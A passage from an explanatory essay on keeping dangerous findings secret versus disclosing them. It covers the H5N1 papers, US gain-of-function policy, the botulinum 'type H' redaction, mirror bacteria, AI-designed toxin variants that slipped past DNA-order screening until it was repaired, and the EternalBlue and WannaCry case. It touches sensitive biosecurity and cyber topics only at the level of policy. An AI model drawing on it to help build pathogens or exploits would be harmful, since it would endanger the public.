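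Pressure alone doesn't seem to explain the board's votes. Officials had the same reasons to want both papers published, and the board considered both under the same agenda, with the same speakers. Yet members agreed on Kawaoka's paper, which used less virulent strains, and split on the more worrying one, which suggests that they were responding to what the papers contained. Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's. A slanted agenda could still have affected the vote on the other paper, because the board would have been tied if three members had voted differently.

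A member could also reasonably change sides without becoming any less afraid of the virus. In the notation used earlier, B is the misuse that secrecy prevents each year and D is the value lost to secrecy. Suppose a member thought in December that redaction would prevent 10 units of harm a year and that managed access would limit the lost value to 3. By March the same person has learned that experts could reconstruct much of the missing material, which cuts B to 5, and that there will be no managed access, which raises D to 8. Redaction has gone from a net gain of 7 a year to a net loss of 3. The figures are invented, but both changes correspond to conclusions reached at the Geneva meeting.

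A reasonable response to new information therefore probably explains most of the reversal, including the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper. The 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper is harder to defend. The six dissenters had the same manuscripts, speakers and briefing as the majority, so the new information did not settle the matter. If the board had needed four-fifths of its votes to recommend publication, as in the earlier rule for five judges, the paper would have fallen three votes short.

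The larger mistake was in December, when the board recommended redaction before anyone had checked that managed access was possible. Researchers made managed access work for some later findings in biology, but in 2012 the legal questions alone were hard. According to a new US policy on dual-use research, restricting publication could make export control laws apply. In May, CIDRAP News reported that the discussions had led to the conclusion that nobody could develop such a system quickly, if at all, although Patterson wrote that efforts to build one were continuing.

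### The Dutch export licence

The American board could only give advice, but the Dutch government claimed the power to stop Fouchier's paper. It said that sending the manuscript to a journal abroad was an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under European rules against the spread of weapons. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Ron Fouchier had never needed an export licence to submit his paper. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled for the government, holding that an exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence had been required, because the center already had one and had nothing left to gain from the case. The dispute left researchers unsure whether they needed permission to submit such work to a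 foreign journal. It also meant that the strongest legal control over either paper belonged to export officials, who had become involved even later than the biosecurity board.

### Moving the review earlier

In its March findings, the board said people should identify dual-use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to publish. American policy has since moved in that direction, mostly by changing who reviews proposals before the government funds them.

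| Date | Measure | Who reviews | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | No general policy | NSABB, at the government's request | After submission to a journal |
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | The agency funding the work | Proposals and progress reports |
| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | The department, above the funding agency | Before funding |
| October 2014 | Pause in funding for some flu, SARS and MERS research | Agency heads, for urgent exceptions | Before or during the work |
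| December 2017 | Health department framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | The department, above the funding agency | Before funding |
| May 2024 | Policy covering dual-use research and pandemic pathogens | Additional high-level review | Before funding |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspending dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding agencies | During the work |
| July 2026 | Ban on funding such research | One independent body, for borderline proposals | Before funding |

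Epstein thinks the 2012 policy would have caught both bird flu studies at the proposal stage. It applied to 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and to seven kinds of result, such as a greater ability to spread. But it set no higher standard for research on a possible pandemic virus than for less dangerous research.

The 2013 framework added a review above the level of the funding agency, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. It also required that the proposed virus be of a kind that could arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because studying a virus that would otherwise never exist creates a risk and offers little benefit. The 2017 rules kept a version of this condition, but the 2024 policy dropped it.

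The 2014 pause followed a series of laboratory accidents, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactivated. None involved gain-of-function research, but they undermined confidence that even the best government laboratories could contain a dangerous virus. Ehrlich wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research.

Under the 2017 framework, the health department reviewed only four proposals in about seven years. It approved two with changes, allowed part of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein contrasts this with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create pathogens covered by the framework. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if even a fraction were right, most of the relevant research never reached the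 reviewers.

One likely weakness was that the agency paying for the work helped decide whether it fell under the rules, and further review depended on that decision. NIH judged that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied to a coronavirus project it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Epstein thinks NIH had the discretion to do this, because the wording required a subjective judgement. NIH has said that the viruses in that project were genetically too different to have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains disputed.

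The 2026 U.S. policy partly addresses this. Researchers must certify whether their proposal could involve dangerous gain-of-function work, their institution must check, and the funding agency must look for cases they have missed. A single outside body will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. It must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have certified as harmless. Even at that maximum, a random audit would miss three out of four wrongly certified proposals, so the policy relies mostly on the earlier checks.

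The policy lists essentially the same seven kinds of result as the 2012 policy, but applies to all disease-causing organisms instead of 15 agents. It bans federal funding for an experiment if one of these results is likely and could do serious harm to society. A study like Fouchier's would probably get no federal money today. That prevents some publication dilemmas, but not those that begin with an unexpected result. A researcher who unexpectedly gets one of the listed results has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy gives little guidance on what to do with the finding after that, and it does not create the managed access system that the board asked for in 2012. It also does not ban research that has no federal funding.

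Critics disagree about whether the new rules are too strict. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, as saying that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad definitions will impede the response to future outbreaks.

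The suspension that began in 2025 affected 40 projects, according to Huxiu, and about half of them were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the new review body existed and agencies had issued their guidance. The deadlines for these steps were in mid-October and mid-November 2026.

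## Botulinum toxin, mirror bacteria and redesigned toxins, 2013–2025

Funding rules can't prevent a dangerous finding that comes from diagnosing a patient. By 2011 the California Department of Public Health, which diagnoses infant botulism, had found an unfamiliar toxin in a sample from a baby with the disease. *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, makes some of the most poisonous substances known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case someone uses the toxins as a weapon. Biologists knew of seven types of the toxin, A to G, and had an antitoxin for each. The department's researchers thought they had found an eighth type, and that no existing antitoxin would work against it.

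The researchers who reported a new botulinum toxin in 2013 kept its genetic sequence secret, and their claim that existing antitoxins could not neutralize it turned out to be wrong. By contrast, a later group published a long warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, and another repaired a weakness in the screening of DNA orders before describing it.

### The toxin called type H

Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California department found that the strain made two toxins, type B and another that they named type H because the available antitoxins did not neutralize it in their tests on mice. In October 2013 they and three colleagues described it in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the researchers themselves proposed leaving out the sequence, which the journal normally requires.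 The plan was to publish it once someone had developed an antitoxin.

Their reasoning was sensible if the claim was right. The sequence would make it easier to obtain the toxin without the bacterium, while doctors and health officials could benefit from knowing that a new type existed. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom the editors had consulted, said that there would be no defense if someone misused the toxin. In WKNO's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013), he called the decision "responsible and prudent". Ronald Atlas, a bioweapons expert at the University of Louisville, also agreed, but worried about what would happen if biologists made a habit of withholding details that others need to repeat their work.

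That December, six biosecurity experts, including Relman, praised the journal in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) for doing what the US biosecurity board had first wanted for the bird flu papers. They also asked how responsible scientists would get the data to confirm the work and make antidotes, who would count as responsible, and whether the secrecy had an end date. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, had understood that people who needed the information would be able to get it, but nobody was responsible for making sure they could.

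### Two years without the strain

Other laboratories lacked the bacterial strain as well as the sequence. The strain was the simplest source of the toxin, which researchers need to test whether an antitoxin works. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked Arnon for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

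| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC asks for the strain |
| May 2012 | Arnon meets officials from the CDC, NIH, the Defense Department and the FBI, who ask for it again |
| September 2012 | An NIH official writes that he has run out of ways to engage constructively with Arnon on the matter |
| October 2013 | The two papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
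| April–May 2014 | California and the federal government correct earlier statements about who had advised secrecy |
| December 2014 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists publish the sequence, and the CDC says the stockpiled antitoxin works |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their full results online |

Researchers outside the government had no more success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked Arnon repeatedly for the sequence, and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel took this to mean that Iranian scientists might use the information for a weapon. He doubted that the sequence alone would get them far, and pointed out that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories elsewhere recognize patients poisoned by the new toxin.

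Arnon did not give NPR an interview, so this account of his reasons relies on his emails and on other people. He worried that someone could demand the sequence under California's public records law and that hackers might steal it. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives. The department later explained that it did not usually identify agents that mattered to national security and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to be cautious. Leonard Smith, an Army researcher and a friend of Arnon's, respected his conviction but wished the Army had received the information two years earlier.

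These are understandable reasons for keeping the sequence off the internet, but much weaker reasons for refusing the strain to the CDC, which routinely handles dangerous microbes and already knew this one existed. If the toxin had resisted every antitoxin, the government would have urgently needed the strain to make a new antitoxin. If it hadn't, the CDC could have said so. The department could therefore have seen that sharing the strain with a competent government laboratory was the right choice without knowing whether existing antitoxins worked.

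### An approval that nobody gave

Readers of the journal had reason to think that others had checked the decision, because an editorial said that a committee representing branches of the US government had reviewed and approved the papers' submission. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. California had told reporters that it was acting at the request of federal agencies, but its director retracted this in April 2014. Arnon himself had written to the editors that the federal government made no such recommendation.

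The biosecurity board, which had spent months on bird flu, played no part. Relman, a member, said that no one on the board had heard of the work until the journal sent it to him. The editors could believe that the government had examined the matter even if officials thought they had only supported publication in general terms. Relman and the other commentators reviewed the decision to withhold, but they all started from the department's claim that no antitoxin worked. None of them could test that claim, so their agreement added little evidence for it.

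One of the journal's reviewers objected. The reviewer accepted that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit of releasing the sequence immediately, but thought that a paper without it had little value for medicine or defense. The reviewer advised waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything. Waiting would also have avoided a side effect of redaction, since the published papers hid the sequence but still revealed a gap in the American stockpile.

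### What other laboratories found

Eric Johnson, who had studied the bacterium for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, found a problem using only the redacted papers. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out that combinations of antitoxins against types A, B and F had protected mice in the California team's tests, which suggested to him a hybrid of A and F. He also noted that when a strain makes a lot of one toxin and a little of another, it is hard to tell which one killed a mouse. But he could not confirm his suspicion without the sequence or the strain. The journal sent his letter to the California department, which chose not to reply.

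The CDC then tested the strain with the University of Wisconsin. Susan Maslanka and her colleagues found that antitoxins against types A and B together blocked its toxins completely, while combinations that lacked either one failed. The antitoxin in the national stockpile contains both and worked in mice and nerve cells. The unusual toxin was a hybrid, as Johnson and Rummel had suspected. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared it to a Swiss Army knife whose scissors come from type F and whose handle comes from type A. The immune system mostly recognizes the type A part, so antibodies against type A still work.

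The California researchers were not obviously careless. They had used an older antitoxin from the Defense Department, which Maslanka suggested to CIDRAP was weaker, though she stressed that she was only guessing. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, adds that existing antitoxins neutralize the hybrid much less efficiently than they do the standard types. The team had seen a real effect but drawn too strong a conclusion from it. Barash and Arnon later helped correct the record by co-writing *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, which reports that antitoxin against type A neutralizes the toxin and recommends calling it HA.

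### How soon could someone have caught the error?

This is an unusually clear case of loss of correction, because the first laboratory to receive the strain overturned the claim. The dates allow a rough estimate of how long secrecy delayed the correction. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, and by December it had enough evidence for the FDA's scientists to consider the sequence safe to publish, so the work took at most 11 months.

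At that pace, if Arnon had handed over the strain at the meeting in May 2012, the answer would have arrived by about April 2013, some five months before the papers announced a toxin with no antitoxin. If he had sent the strain when the CDC first asked, the answer would have come by the end of 2012.

Publishing the sequence in October 2013 would have helped less than sharing the strain. Specialists could have compared the sequence with those of known toxins within days, and many would have noticed its resemblance to types A and F. But the California team had the sequence and still judged the toxin to be new, so a comparison might not have settled the argument. Someone would have had to test an antitoxin. Johnson's laboratory could have made and purified the toxin for the test, but this would have taken time, and the CDC had the strain within three months of publication. The missing sequence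 therefore probably prolonged the error by a few months, and the missing strain by up to two years.

The secrecy was meant to end when an antitoxin became available. The stockpile probably met that condition before the papers came out, but the people who could have discovered this did not have the strain. A group that plans to keep a secret until some event happens should check that somebody will be able to tell when it has happened.

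Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board and one of the six experts who had praised the redaction, still defended it in 2015. He thought the researchers had acted responsibly and the journal had found a good way to warn people without helping an attacker. But he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and should have been given the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. Government scientists eventually had to sequence the strain again. Keim suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that a sunset clause could force its release, so that nobody could use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

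Lewis and colleagues lean somewhat more toward disclosure. They think the worst case for this toxin was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, since even state weapons programs had found toxins hard to spread widely. They therefore think faster assessment of the risk was worth at least limited disclosure. As rules of thumb for judging a finding's danger, they suggest asking how much it adds to what is already available and treating the hardest missing piece of a weapon as the most dangerous one to reveal. That piece may be practical know-how instead of an experimental result. They regard uncertainty as a reason for caution, but think it also makes information that clarifies the danger very valuable. For type H, the easiest way to get such information was to test an existing antitoxin at the CDC.

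### Mirror bacteria: a danger that nobody has built

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form, and a mirror bacterium would use the other. None exists, and making one would be very difficult and expensive. But immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies.

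In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favorite. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes John Glass, who was there, as saying that everybody thought the idea was cool. The foundation funded early work, as did agencies in China and Germany. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, but the meeting had no immunologist or infectious disease specialist to pursue the warning. Glass also says that the biologists didn't know about the chemists, who didn't know how far the biologists had got. The facts were divided among people as in a hidden profile, but some of those people weren't at the meeting.

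Around the same time, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including this one. The more he read about immunity and ecology, the more worried he became. He wasn't an expert in all the relevant fields, so he started calling specialists. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, the microbiologist who had backed the type H redaction, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

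Relman took the argument to ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew, who couldn't find a mistake in it either. Through late 2023 and early 2024 this grew into an organized attempt to prove the argument wrong. Some of the people involved had good reason to want it to be wrong. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had shared the 2019 grant for mirror-life research. Glass had spent much of 20 years on related work, and says he began to feel ill as he went through the arguments.

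How much should it count that these experts found no flaw? Suppose there was one, and that each expert independently had a 20% chance of spotting it (an invented figure). The chance that ten experts would all miss it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%,

and for 30 experts it is about 0.1%. The real evidence is weaker than this, because the experts weren't independent. They heard the argument from the same few people, and nobody can test it directly without making the organism. Still, it is far better than the type H claim had in 2013, when no outside laboratory had the chance to look for a flaw in the work itself.

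### Why the group published

During the second half of 2024, the group wrote down its case and briefed officials at the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. It reached the Chinese government indirectly. On December 12, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* together with a 299-page technical report. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the 38 included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

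Biosecurity researchers often keep quiet about new dangers by informal custom, so publishing was not the obvious choice. In remarks that ZME Science repeats, Adamala said she and her colleagues had time for a conversation and wanted the paper to start a global one. She told Noema that scientists usually wait until something happens, but that in this case it would be too late by then.

There were other good reasons to publish. The people closest to making mirror bacteria were scientists with harmless aims, who would have continued unless someone warned them. Keeping the danger secret among a few dozen experts could not have stopped laboratories in several countries from doing the work, or agencies from funding it. The group also had little basic information to protect, since the idea and a short version of the warning had been in print for decades. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion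 about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), the press release from Glass's institute, put the ability to make mirror bacteria at least ten years away, which left time to agree on limits before anyone could misuse the idea.

However, publishing the warning may have given someone the idea of making mirror bacteria to cause harm. James Smith, who runs the nonprofit that grew out of the project, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that a person with that aim is now his main worry. He also cites estimates that making the bacteria would take $500 million to $1 billion, starting from today's science. Few groups have that much money, and those that do could probably have found the idea themselves. This favors telling the defenders, by Lewis and colleagues' reasoning about sophisticated adversaries.

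The report's length also matters because it left room for the reasoning, which outsiders could then challenge. A short warning would have been safer in one respect, but outsiders could only have decided whether to trust its authors.

### The critics and the meetings

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and wants people to distinguish these molecules from a living cell. He thinks mirror versions of some of the cell's machinery could help produce medicines, and that a broad ban would be premature. Other scientists pointed out that some sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even in microbes that cause disease, and that the immune system can recognize both. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin put mirror life at "position 382" on a list of possible harms to humanity,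 though he wants the discussion to continue.

The sugar argument shows that some immune recognition might survive, but that may not be enough. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was at first unworried because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps, in which the immune system has to detect an invader. Experiments on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, could reduce the uncertainty without creating the danger.

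People who signed the warning disagree about what to do. George Church of Harvard signed it but said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that a moratorium is something "only the good guys are going to sign up for". He would prefer to track purchases of the materials needed to make mirror life. Smith replies, in effect, that a pause is easy to undo if the danger turns out to be small, but nobody can take back the knowledge of how to make mirror life. He wants limits set well before the final step, because a norm that allows everything short of that step leaves no safety margin if someone ignores it.

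In 2025 the discussion moved into public institutions. The group planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In an April slide presentation to the National Academies (2025), it estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away and said that nobody should create them. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells, and a German expert committee endorsed the risk analysis. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the dangers.

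There is now broad agreement that nobody should make a mirror organism, at least on present evidence. According to Ornes, scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to allow and who would enforce a limit. The private phase lasted almost three years from Esvelt's dinner with Relman, but it seems to have done little harm because the technology was so far off. The delay would have been harder to defend if someone had been close to making a mirror organism.

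### AI-redesigned toxins: fix first, then publish

Companies that make custom DNA check each order, usually with software that compares it with known dangerous sequences. AI tools for designing proteins created a problem for this software because they can give a protein a quite different sequence while keeping its shape, and perhaps its effect, much the same.

A Microsoft-led team began investigating the problem in 2023 and published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) in *Science* in October 2025. The team used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 potentially dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The tools differed widely in how many variants they caught, and none was reliable enough. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

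The team kept the weakness confidential while it worked with the makers of the screening tools to fix it, much as computer security researchers do with a software flaw. After the repairs, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the originals. The 3% they missed still matter, but a company that screens orders can also ask who its customers are and what they want the DNA for.

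The paper describes the weakness and the repair in general terms. The team did not publish the riskier data and code, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds them instead. Researchers who want access have to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and IBBIS decides whether to grant it with the help of experts. The most hazardous material has the tightest restrictions. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service running.

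This is very close to what the US biosecurity board had wanted for the bird flu papers, and to Keim's neutral third party. It answers most of the questions Casadevall and colleagues asked in 2013, but it depends heavily on one organization's judgement. If IBBIS turns down a capable critic, outsiders may never learn what that person would have found, so it would help to know how many requests IBBIS refuses and why.

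### Someone who can act on the secret

These cases differ partly because the problems were different. Microsoft's team had found a flaw in software that its makers could change. The mirror-life group was warning about something that didn't exist yet. The California department had a natural toxin that could already poison people, and such a discovery was unusual for the department.

But the department could have done the most useful thing the other two groups did, which was to take the problem to people who could do something about it, and this didn't require publishing anything. Esvelt and Relman sought out specialists who might refute them, and Microsoft went to the companies whose tools had failed. For type H, the department could have gone to the CDC, which had the skill to test the claim and the authority to act on the result, and was already asking for the strain.

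The department could have sent the strain to the CDC in 2011, given the sequence to a neutral custodian and invited a skeptic such as Johnson to examine both. It could also have promised to publish everything after a year unless the CDC confirmed that the existing antitoxins failed. With a deadline like this, people who want to extend the secrecy have to produce evidence for it. The sequence would have stayed out of an attacker's hands while there was reason to fear it, and the journal would probably never have announced that the toxin had no antitoxin.

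## EternalBlue and the US process for secret software flaws

Microsoft's team got the weakness in DNA screening repaired by telling the companies whose software had it. A spy agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can likewise tell the maker, which then writes a patch that protects everyone who installs it. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign governments, terrorists or criminals. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while no patch exists, because the maker has typically had zero days to work on it.

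The agency can't keep using a flaw for long after disclosing it, since its targets will install the patch too. In the basic calculation, B is then mostly the intelligence the agency collects, rather than the misuse it prevents, and D is the protection everyone else goes without.

### From secret tool to WannaCry

EternalBlue was the National Security Agency's name for a tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network. It let the agency run its own code on a remote machine without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. One compared using it to fishing with dynamite. They also said that NSA staff had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

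| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012 or earlier | The NSA begins using EternalBlue |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers starts to publish stolen NSA tools |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million, mostly for restoring and upgrading computers after the attack. A security researcher limited the damage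 by finding a web address in the code that worked as an off switch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

### Keeping the flaw and losing it

The NSA failed to guard the tool, and nobody defends that failure. It is much less clear whether the agency was also wrong to keep the flaw secret in the first place.

The case for keeping EternalBlue secret rests on the intelligence the agency gathered with it, which former officials described as extraordinary. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued more generally that the government might need some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." EternalBlue may well have been such a flaw, but the operations are secret, so outsiders can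 rely only on the accounts of people who worked on them.

If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, the patch would have been about five years old when WannaCry struck, and far fewer machines would have lacked it. Users instead had 59 days to install the patch before the attack. Most infected computers ran versions of Windows that had a patch available, so their owners share some of the responsibility.

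The warning to Microsoft may also have come late. The Shadow Brokers had been publishing NSA tools for about seven months before the patch appeared. It is not public when the agency realized that the stolen tools included EternalBlue, and until then it may have hoped they didn't. But the case for keeping a flaw secret is very weak once its owner has good reason to think a thief has it.

A secret tool can be lost through use as well as theft, because using it gives the target a chance to discover the flaw it exploits. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group had used closely related NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have copied them from an attack it observed.

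### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses a committee procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which software flaws to keep secret. ("Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake.) The Obama administration set up the process, largely in secret. The Trump administration published the charter in November 2017, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about hoarded flaws and lost hacking tools.

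Under the charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), disclosure is the default unless there is a demonstrable "overriding interest" in using the flaw. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation. If other agencies object, the matter goes to a board with members from ten bodies:

- the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence
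- the Defense Department, including the NSA and Cyber Command
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- the departments of Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce
- the White House budget office.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and whether the government could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with companies and foreign partners. It has options between disclosure and silence, such as telling allied governments or publishing advice that protects users without describing the flaw.

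Board members try to reach consensus and vote by majority if they can't. An agency that loses can appeal to a higher White House committee. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the flaw every year until the flaw becomes public or the government discloses it. This is better than the usual process for classified documents because it makes officials consider the value lost to secrecy as well as the harm from disclosure.

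However, nobody on the board represents software makers or foreign users, and no member's main job is privacy. The health department has no permanent seat, although hospitals were among WannaCry's most visible victims. Other agencies may take part if they can show a stake in a particular flaw, but they would first have to know that it exists. As in a hidden profile, the board may therefore lack facts that only an absent person knows, such as how long a hospital takes to update its scanners. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat, even though it is probably one of the main agencies submitting flaws for review.

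Some flaws never reach the board because the charter exempts those covered by agreements with partners and those connected with sensitive operations. The rules for these exemptions are classified. An agency that buys a hacking tool under a confidentiality agreement might therefore avoid review. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Congress learns each year how many flaws the agencies submitted and how many they excluded, but only in a classified report.

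The public gets only a one-page report, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which appears to be the latest count available. It lists the number of flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023 as 39, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years. Because the ten make up a quarter of the total, they are fairly good evidence that the later reviews are more than a formality. But the report doesn't give the number of flaws kept secret, so 39 could be nearly all the flaws the board saw or a small fraction of them. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. The intelligence agencies also don't record how many of the 39 flaws the software makers patched, so the government can't tell how much protection its disclosures provided.

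### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The board asks whether others will find a flaw, and the answer depends partly on the rediscovery rate, r. Two research teams published conflicting estimates of r in 2017.

Ablon and Bogart, of the American research organization RAND, had rare access to a private stockpile for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). A group they code-named BUSBY gave them data on more than 200 zero-day exploits (tools that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. Over 90 days the figure was under 1%, and over all 14 years it was 40%.

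Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties reported the same serious flaw to its maker. They found duplicates for 12.7% of 2,679 records from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

The table puts these figures into e^(−rt) with t set to five years, roughly how long the NSA used EternalBlue. It also includes a second RAND figure, Ablon and Bogart's estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. If the rate of loss is constant, r is 1/6.9, or about 0.145.

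| Source of the rate | r per year | Chance still unique after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, share of stockpile found in a year | 0.057 | 75% |
| Ablon and Bogart, from average life | 0.145 | 48% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 0.108 | 58% |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 0.127 | 53% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 0.219 | 33% |

The two studies' results are therefore closer than they appear from the headline numbers. The RAND figures differ from each other partly because the 5.7% is a median over one-year windows, while the average life is measured from each exploit's discovery. An exploit's life can also end because the person who found the flaw publishes it, which isn't rediscovery.

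The remaining gap has several likely causes. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could use in operations, and probably looked in different places and used different methods than people who report bugs for a reward. The public reports cover a wider range of flaws, including many that automated testing can find. Rediscovery also seems more common for less serious flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates turned up for 17% of its most serious flaws and 28% of those one level down.

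Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate only if someone reported it before the patch came out, since people have little reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. RAND could count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. If a Russian agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and also kept it secret, RAND would have counted that flaw as undiscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry less about flaws becoming public than the RAND study might suggest. They fear that someone else will find the same flaw and also keep it secret, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

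The history of the higher estimate shows how open data let outsiders find errors. In July 2017 Herr and colleagues put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year and suggested that flaws the US government was keeping might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. A blogger who checked their spreadsheet argued in *Something is very wrong with Belfer bug* (CyberSecPolitics, 2017) that most of the Chrome duplicates were false. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier admitted the mistake in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). Google's testing software had generated many of the duplicates automatically, and others came from the same person reporting a flaw twice. Herr and Schneier also withdrew the claim about government flaws, which they said had only been a thought experiment. The corrected Chrome rate was about three percentage points lower, so the blogger was right about the error but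 the main finding survived. Outsiders cannot check RAND's data in this way because the data remain private.

Neither rate includes theft. If secrets leak at a yearly rate λ, the chance that one stays safe for t years is e^(−(r + λ)t). With RAND's r of 0.057 and an invented λ of 0.05, the chance of lasting five years falls from 75% to 59%. A theft can also expose many flaws at once, as the Shadow Brokers' did. A board that judges flaws one at a time could have good reasons to keep each one secret and still build up a stockpile that would be too dangerous if stolen.

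### What AI tools have changed

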